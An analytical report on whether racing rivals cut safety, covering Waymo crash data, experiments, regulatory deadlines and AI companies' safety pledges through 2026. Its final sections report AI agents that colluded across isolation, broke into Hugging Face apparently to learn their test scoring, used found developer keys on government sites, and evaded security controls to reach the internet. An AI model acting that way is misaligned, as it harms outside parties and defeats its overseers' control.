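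The company now reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo did this analysis itself, in three steps. First, it counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules oblige it to file, regardless of who was at fault. Then it estimates how often people crash in the same cities, using police records and total mileage. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Finally, it compares the two rates:

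- Human drivers: 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 over 271.3 million miles.
- Waymo: 0.67 per million miles, or about 182.

The difference is the 841 crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the result does not depend on that correction. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because people have far more injury crashes in San Francisco (6.71 per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles). Waymo's own rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles.

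Waymo also publishes its mileage in each city and the identification number of each federal crash report so that others can redo the count (Waymo, 2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The most comparable figure in Waymo's first release, at 22 million miles, was 48% fewer police-reported crashes (Waymo, 2024). The institute found a higher crash rate than for human drivers in Austin, but Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025, so that result probably rests on few miles.

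Crash statistics can be used to check a firm's safety promises only after a great deal of driving. GM credited Cruise with more than 5 million driverless miles. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, an average driver would have had one or two crashes causing serious injury over that distance. Cruise's accident in October 2023 therefore could not show whether its cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers. A new firm needs some other check, such as a permit that depends on its testing procedures.

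The figures also leave out incidents that do not involve a collision. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge (2026) noted that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reported that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The order covers paid rides and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo says the incidents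 caused no collisions or injuries.

By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway rides in other states, where California's order did not apply. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Testing continues with trained staff on board (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

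This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The second halt suggests that the company returned to freeways before its software could handle them reliably. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls on a single day, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

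### Lead, money or culture?

Waymo's record fits the prediction that a firm with a large lead gives up part of it for safety. In 2018 even Travis Kalanick, Uber's former CEO, agreed that people generally saw Google as the leader. In March 2026 he called Waymo "obviously" ahead of Tesla and complained that Waymo lacked urgency, according to Electrek's *Former Uber CEO says Waymo 'obviously' ahead of Tesla in robotaxi race*.

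Money also affected how careful firms were, but Alphabet's patience probably mattered more than its wealth. Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* noted that Alphabet has much more money than GM, and that its founders control the company and can fund Waymo for as long as they like. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which was not enough to make Cruise careful, and it wanted large revenues by 2025. Alphabet funded Waymo for more than a decade with little commercial return.

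Culture is the hardest of the three to judge, because Waymo differed from its rivals in all of them at once. Its publication of safety data is weak evidence of openness, since publishing is easy for a firm with good results. Uber is a better test, because it adopted much stricter rules after the Tempe crash while it was still a follower with the same owners. Its position in the race therefore did not force it to test carelessly, although it changed its habits only after a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and a federal investigation.

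Expansion has not visibly worsened Waymo's crash record on city streets.

| Driverless miles analyzed | Reduction in injury crashes | Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 million (to June 2024) | 73% | Not given |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 95% |

Because the injury figure stayed at 82% between the last two analyses, the extra 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones. But the figures cover only five metropolitan areas, and any decline in safety would probably appear first in newer cities and on unfamiliar kinds of road. The freeway incidents fit this pattern and suggest that Waymo has begun to expand faster than its software can safely manage in some places, although no rival was close enough to force it to. The DMV stepped in before anyone was hurt, using a power over permits that Arizona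 did not have over Uber in 2018.

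## What larger samples and experiments show

The histories of Intel, Merck, the aircraft makers, Facebook and the driverless-car companies are well documented mostly because something went wrong, and courts, legislators and investigators then made private emails and test records public. When a firm quietly delays a product to run more tests and nothing goes wrong, nobody sues it, and its managers' reasons stay in its files. Pfizer's wait in 2020 is an exception because the vaccine was front-page news.

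Finding out whether racing does harm requires looking at products that caused no trouble as well as those that did. Suppose 1,000 products reach the market, half of them in close races, and 2% of each half turn out to be dangerous. Racing makes no difference here, yet ten of the twenty dangerous products came from close races, and a search of those ten firms' emails would probably turn up somebody worrying about a competitor. Some researchers have avoided looking only at failures by counting every case in a large population or running experiments, but most of them studied weightlifters, garages or biologists, not firms close to a decisive lead.

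### Followers and risk

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Lerner studied the computer disk drive industry, where racing is relatively easy to identify. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when many new firms were entering, both cases in which one rival's position should matter less.

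This fits the prediction that followers push harder, but Lerner measured innovation, not safety. A leader may also move slowly to protect its current income rather than out of caution. Igami, who modeled the same industry from 1981 to 1998, attributes at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and newcomers to the fear that a new product would reduce sales of the old one. That explanation doesn't apply to Waymo, which had no older taxi business to protect, but it could make other leaders look more cautious than they are.

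Weightlifting gives a direct measure of risk because lifters announce the weight they will attempt before they try it. They get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their best successful attempt at each counts toward the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same athlete at different stages of a single competition, so differences in strength between athletes cannot explain the results below.

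| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with being first |
| --- | --- |
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Athletes took the most risk in sixth place, and from about seventeenth place down they took no more risk than the leader. The two largest differences in risk between neighboring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. Accounting for the effect of earlier lifts on rank raises the estimate for sixth place to at least 1.8 kg, half the usual increase between attempts.

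This study matches the second prediction more closely than any other. Lifters who are behind but still in contention gamble, and those too far back to win a medal stop gambling. Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were at least 10% more likely to succeed with a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first, probably because leaders feel more pressure. It is unclear how much of this applies to companies, because a failed lift sets back only the lifter and the contest is over within hours.

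The pattern does not appear in every contest either. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* used a natural experiment in which professional teams competed in two stages from unequal starting positions. The trailing teams did not take the extra risks theory predicts.

### A race game with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the subject more directly by having players choose between speed and safety. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.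 The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the two were tied, they shared the points.

Unsafe moves also created a risk of losing everything, equal to the share of rounds a player had chosen unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even in the 90% group, the incentive to play unsafe was strong. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, nine safe moves earn 9 points plus half the prize, or 59 points. Replacing one of them with an unsafe move wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected score of about 99.

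Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players in the 90% group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, so their later findings need to be confirmed by a new experiment.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9. The evidence on race position was weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two full statistical models, a result barely significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.048). In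 the other model the effect was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). For players whose own last move had been unsafe, the estimates lean slightly toward leaders taking more risk.

The paper's title therefore overstates its findings. Winners had on average played unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves were faster, but it means that many leaders got ahead by taking risks. The penalty also applied only to players who won or tied, so a follower who took risks and still lost faced no penalty. Uber, by contrast, had to answer for the death in Tempe although it was behind Waymo. The harm in the game also fell only on the player who took the risk, while the most pessimistic models of AI races assume that it is shared.

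The experiment gives weak support to the predictions that followers gamble and that leaders give up part of their lead for safety. The stronger finding is that people copy what a rival has just done, whatever their position, which none of the four predictions covers. Intel and AMD did something similar when each brought forward its 1 GHz chip in response to the other. Copying can also lead to safer play, as players were more likely to switch to safe play when their rival had just played safe.

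### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals, so they lost some of the credit but far from all of it.

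Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, then looked at 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the result, and scores how well each proposed shape fits the measurements. Measures of product quality are rarely this objective. To find the most tempting projects, Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations from what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

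High-potential projects (at the 90th percentile of this ranking) were 60% more likely than low-potential ones (at the 10th) to end in an identifiable race between teams. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner; the average project took about 18 months from data to submission. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which would put a typical one below roughly three-quarters of the low-potential structures.

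Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were simply harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of each molecule hardly changed the result. They also compared other scientists with government-funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams had less reason to race, since they published only about 20% of their structures in journals, against more than 80% for other scientists. Their work worsened less on the promising proteins than other scientists' work did, which suggests that difficulty was not the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project sounded to researchers in several fields. Those who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and run fewer checks.

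This strongly supports the prediction that safety falls when rivals are close, if quality is taken as a proxy for safety. But laboratories keep their progress secret, so the scientists did not know whether they were ahead or behind. They were responding to the chance that somebody else was working on the same protein. In the race models, firms that are unsure of their position should cut fewer corners than firms that know they are level.

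The damage was also mostly reversible, unlike the damage from Merck's mistake with Vioxx. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, with a wider range under other assumptions about the cost of a repeat.

### When customers want the rule broken

In Klein and Leffler's model, the threat of losing customers keeps a firm honest. This works only if the customers want honesty. Drivers who take an old car for an emissions test usually want it to pass regardless of how much it pollutes.

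New York State licenses private garages to do these tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. A pass could be worth a lot to a garage because the driver might come back for repairs for years. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time.

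The researchers could not see which passes were fraudulent, so they had to infer it. They argue that differences between vehicles, such as newer or better-kept cars in areas with more garages, are very unlikely to explain the result. They have good evidence for this, because competition raised leniency most where results were easiest to manipulate. New York tests cars built before 1996 by measuring their exhaust, which mechanics can manipulate by temporarily adjusting the engine or even testing a different car. It tests newer cars by reading the car's own computer.

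New garages were more lenient than established ones facing the same competition, which fits the idea that followers gamble, since a new business has few customers and poor odds of survival. When competition increased, garages whose customers were unlikely to leave became less lenient than others. This contradicts the fourth prediction, that captive customers make a firm behave worse. The difference lies in who is harmed. Facebook's users were themselves harmed by the loss of privacy, so their ability to leave protected them. Dirty exhaust harms everyone in the city but does the driver little harm, so drivers' ability to leave rewards garages that cheat.

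The fourth prediction should therefore apply only to promises that customers value. If a commitment protects outsiders at customers' expense, a firm could find it easier to keep after losing its rivals.

Competition improves some kinds of conduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and concludes that competition deters misconduct. The two studies may disagree because an employer loses money, and possibly its reputation, when a worker is injured, while a garage that wrongly passes a car loses nothing unless an inspector notices. Neither study tested this explanation.

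Profit may matter as much as the number of rivals. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits went on to have more accidents and incidents, particularly among smaller airlines. This fits Klein and Leffler's point about thin margins and indirectly supports the third prediction, if comfortable leaders are usually profitable. However, accidents are rare, bad management could cause both losses and crashes, and a rich parent company does not guarantee care, as Cruise showed.

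### Regulators in a hurry

Outside checks were much of the reason promises held in the cases where they did, so it matters whether those checks weaken under time pressure. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, which in 2008 was ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. The system made drugs available sooner. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

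In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were much more likely to have severe safety problems later. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers. A senior official objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter published corrected figures that July.

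| Version | Approved just before the deadline | Other drugs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, same years (1993–2005) | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Corrected and extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch", according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The last row comes from Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The direction of the effect stayed the same in each revision, but the ratio fell by more than half. The samples are also small. In the corrected version, 15% of 88 drugs is about 13 and 5% of 226 is about 11, so reclassifying a handful could change the ratio a lot. Since the near-deadline group was only 28% of the total, Carpenter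 and the FDA official must have been using very different definitions of "just before".

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline, this time in a longer sample. They suspected that deadlines harmed the last stages of review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage known risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a reputation to defend, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

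*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports results similar to Carpenter's for other deadlines. Approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where no rule requires it. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the 8.3% that an even spread would give. Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reports of serious harm, including deaths, especially those that regulators had hurried most. Regulators may leave difficult applications until the end of the year, which would produce some of the same pattern. Even so, rushed approval probably carries some extra risk, though the size of that risk is very uncertain.

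This evidence does not test the four predictions directly, because the FDA is not competing with anyone. It does qualify the condition attached to the fourth prediction, that an outside check can replace the threat of losing customers. The FDA's two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines set a minimum time, whereas a review deadline sets a maximum, which can lead the regulator to hurry along with the companies.

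### Promises without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a program in which members promised to improve their safety and environmental practices. At first it had no outside auditors and no real penalty for members that did nothing.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, and by some measures more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that from 1988 to 2001, plants owned by members released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

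However, the same two researchers estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. Firms choose whether to join, so both estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between joiners and others. But it is hard to see why the same flaw in that adjustment would make members look worse on pollution and better on accidents.

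A likelier explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Members kept the part of their promise that also benefited them. The trade association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, after the years these studies cover.

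## What AI companies have promised and done, 2018-2026

The chemical firms in Responsible Care made promises that no outsider could enforce, and the companies building the most capable AI have mostly done the same. Three American companies have led the race to build frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have followed at varying distances. Many of these companies' leaders believe that winning could bring a decisive advantage and that a disaster would harm everyone, as in the most pessimistic race models.

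### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with far less money and computing power than Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014. In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

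In the two-team race model, this promise lowers enmity. If the follower would gladly help the leader, and enmity therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 can choose full safety instead of a safety level of 0.125. But OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was behind and had no product.

A year later, Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI put the clause in doubt. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the deal would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. In Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor, so the conversation itself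 remains in dispute.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without the Charter's clause about stepping aside for a safer project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, since the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he does not say what would trigger such a period, and he does not mention that OpenAI might stop competing.

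Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the clause. One respectable reason might be that combining two leading laboratories would further concentrate control of AI. Altman argues that no small group of companies should control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Tech Brew, insiders told the New Yorker that the Charter no longer guides the company's behavior.

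The clause would be hard to apply now even if OpenAI meant to honor it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed that July, stated that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signer wrote that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The two-year trigger has arguably been met. But the clause also requires a rival to get close to AGI "before we do", and it leaves OpenAI to decide whether that rival is safety-conscious. When several companies are a few months apart, each can say that no rival is ahead of it.

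### A fifth of the computing power

By July 2023 OpenAI was the leading AI company. It had released GPT-4 in March, and rivals needed most of a year to match it. On 5 July it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

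OpenAI broke up the team less than a year later. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI's managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

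OpenAI argued that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not one team, and told US senators in 2024 that it was still keeping it. This has some support, since OpenAI wrote in the announcement that many teams would contribute. But it introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence near the start, and people inside and outside the company understood the 20% to be for that team. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued in May 2024 for putting more effort into testing models under development than into theories about future ones. That is a defensible research judgment, but it doesn't explain why a team that had been publicly promised chips could not get them.

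The wording made the pledge hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. "Secured to date" also tied the amount to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledged share would shrink as the company bought more chips. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled its total every year, even the generous reading of 20 units a year would amount to 20% of the total in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and under 1% in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have met the pledge, and it has apparently published no figures that would let anyone check.

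This case counts against the prediction that a company with a comfortable lead gives up part of it for safety. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had about as large a lead as any company has had in this race, yet the team never got close to its promised share of chips. Five of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and the staff forced his return. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. By the time OpenAI closed the team, Google and Anthropic had largely caught up.

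### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise while it was behind the leader. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required precautions. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to meet the precautions for the next level.

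The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, with stronger filters and security, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. But Anthropic met its own deadline partly by making the requirement easier. About a week before the release, it narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

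In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest precautions are in the second group. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

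Anthropic's reasons included that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not acted, and that no company could reach the highest security levels without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. This is a serious argument, because a lone pause could raise the total risk if a less careful company took the lead. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won trust and recruits with it. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

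Under the new condition, the promise binds Anthropic only when it is ahead, which is when a firm loses least by holding back, according to the race models. The promise does not apply in a close race, and Anthropic itself decides whether the race is close.

The same month, Anthropic kept a different kind of promise by refusing to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. According to Desmarais, the government responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering federal staff to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favor of Claude.

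### Clauses about what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

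The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, withholding it protects nobody and only drives away OpenAI's customers. This works for some harms: if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second such model adds less danger than the first. It works badly for loss of control over an AI system, because each careless developer adds a separate chance of disaster. OpenAI also decides for itself whether all four conditions are met. If two companies have such clauses, a careless release by a third could lead both to loosen their safeguards.

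By spring 2025, the leading companies all had clauses that tied their safeguards to what rivals did. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that Google's decision to adopt the measures might depend on whether others did. OpenAI got most of the criticism because its wording was the plainest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were trading the lead every few weeks that spring, and in January DeepSeek had released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

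The other developers promised less or promised later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Google and Meta did so. Meta's framework commits the company to stop developing a model if it finds a catastrophic risk it cannot reduce, which on paper is as strict as anything Anthropic had written. But Meta's habit of releasing models for anyone to download made mistakes harder to undo. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. xAI issued a draft framework on time, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and published it that August, after it had released Grok 4.

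In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments covered testing and transparency in general terms. Chinese developers trail the leaders and release many of their best models for download. This helps them win users from American companies, but they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

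The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies were in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The institute has a position to promote, and it gives companies credit for publishing documents as well as for acting on them. Still, the ranking is some evidence that the followers were no more careful than the leaders.

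### Claude Mythos and the June withdrawals

Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in April 2026. Investors valued each at about $800 billion, according to Desmarais. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

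Anthropic did hold back a product when its closest rival was level with it, but its restraint had limits. The partners included large customers, the announcement was excellent publicity for Anthropic's technology, and the company could keep using Mythos for its own work. A better internal model helps build the next one, as Choi and colleagues point out, so a company that keeps a model off the market can lose sales without slowing its progress.

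In June the US government took frontier models off the market, which no company had done. It pulled Anthropic's best models for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Its powers over exports and influence over release dates made it a partial outside check on the companies. But the check applied to releases, and the companies' most serious failures that summer happened inside their own laboratories.

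### The July break-in and OpenAI's first pause

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or browsing websites.) METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

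Fortune reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the pause covered some of the company's frontier training, and new monitoring of its agents added about 20% in computing overhead. That is comparable to the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI had promised to safety research three years earlier. Anthropic said it saw no need to pause.

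OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a company in a close race will stop when it can see the harm. The break-in hit an outside company, the agents left records, and the damage was traced to OpenAI within weeks. In these respects it was more like Uber's crash in Tempe than the heart attacks linked to Merck's Vioxx. Like Uber, OpenAI stopped after the harm was done.

### September: agreement to slow down

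In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports.

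By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips they use, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. Altman accepted that a shift toward safety would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to keep confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reported that on 23 September Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards.

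Companies give up nothing by agreeing in this way until one of them slows down. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said in January that they would pause if everyone else did, and Fudenberg and Koh's model explains why two such firms can go on racing. However, OpenAI did stop again two days after Altman's speech. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. In one case agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company later linked the pause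 to a model that had got around its security controls and reached the internet without permission.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced training pauses of their own by early December. Google and xAI had no public failure on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, so this doesn't show that they would have refused to pause after one.

President Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but he rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". On 29 September, four days after OpenAI's pause, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Under the accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which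 owns xAI) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The Accord's signers, like the vaccine makers, are rivals who made a promise together. The vaccine makers pledged to meet a standard the FDA had already set, but the Accord's signers promised to hire auditors before anyone had written the standards. None of the published deadlines requires a company to slow down.

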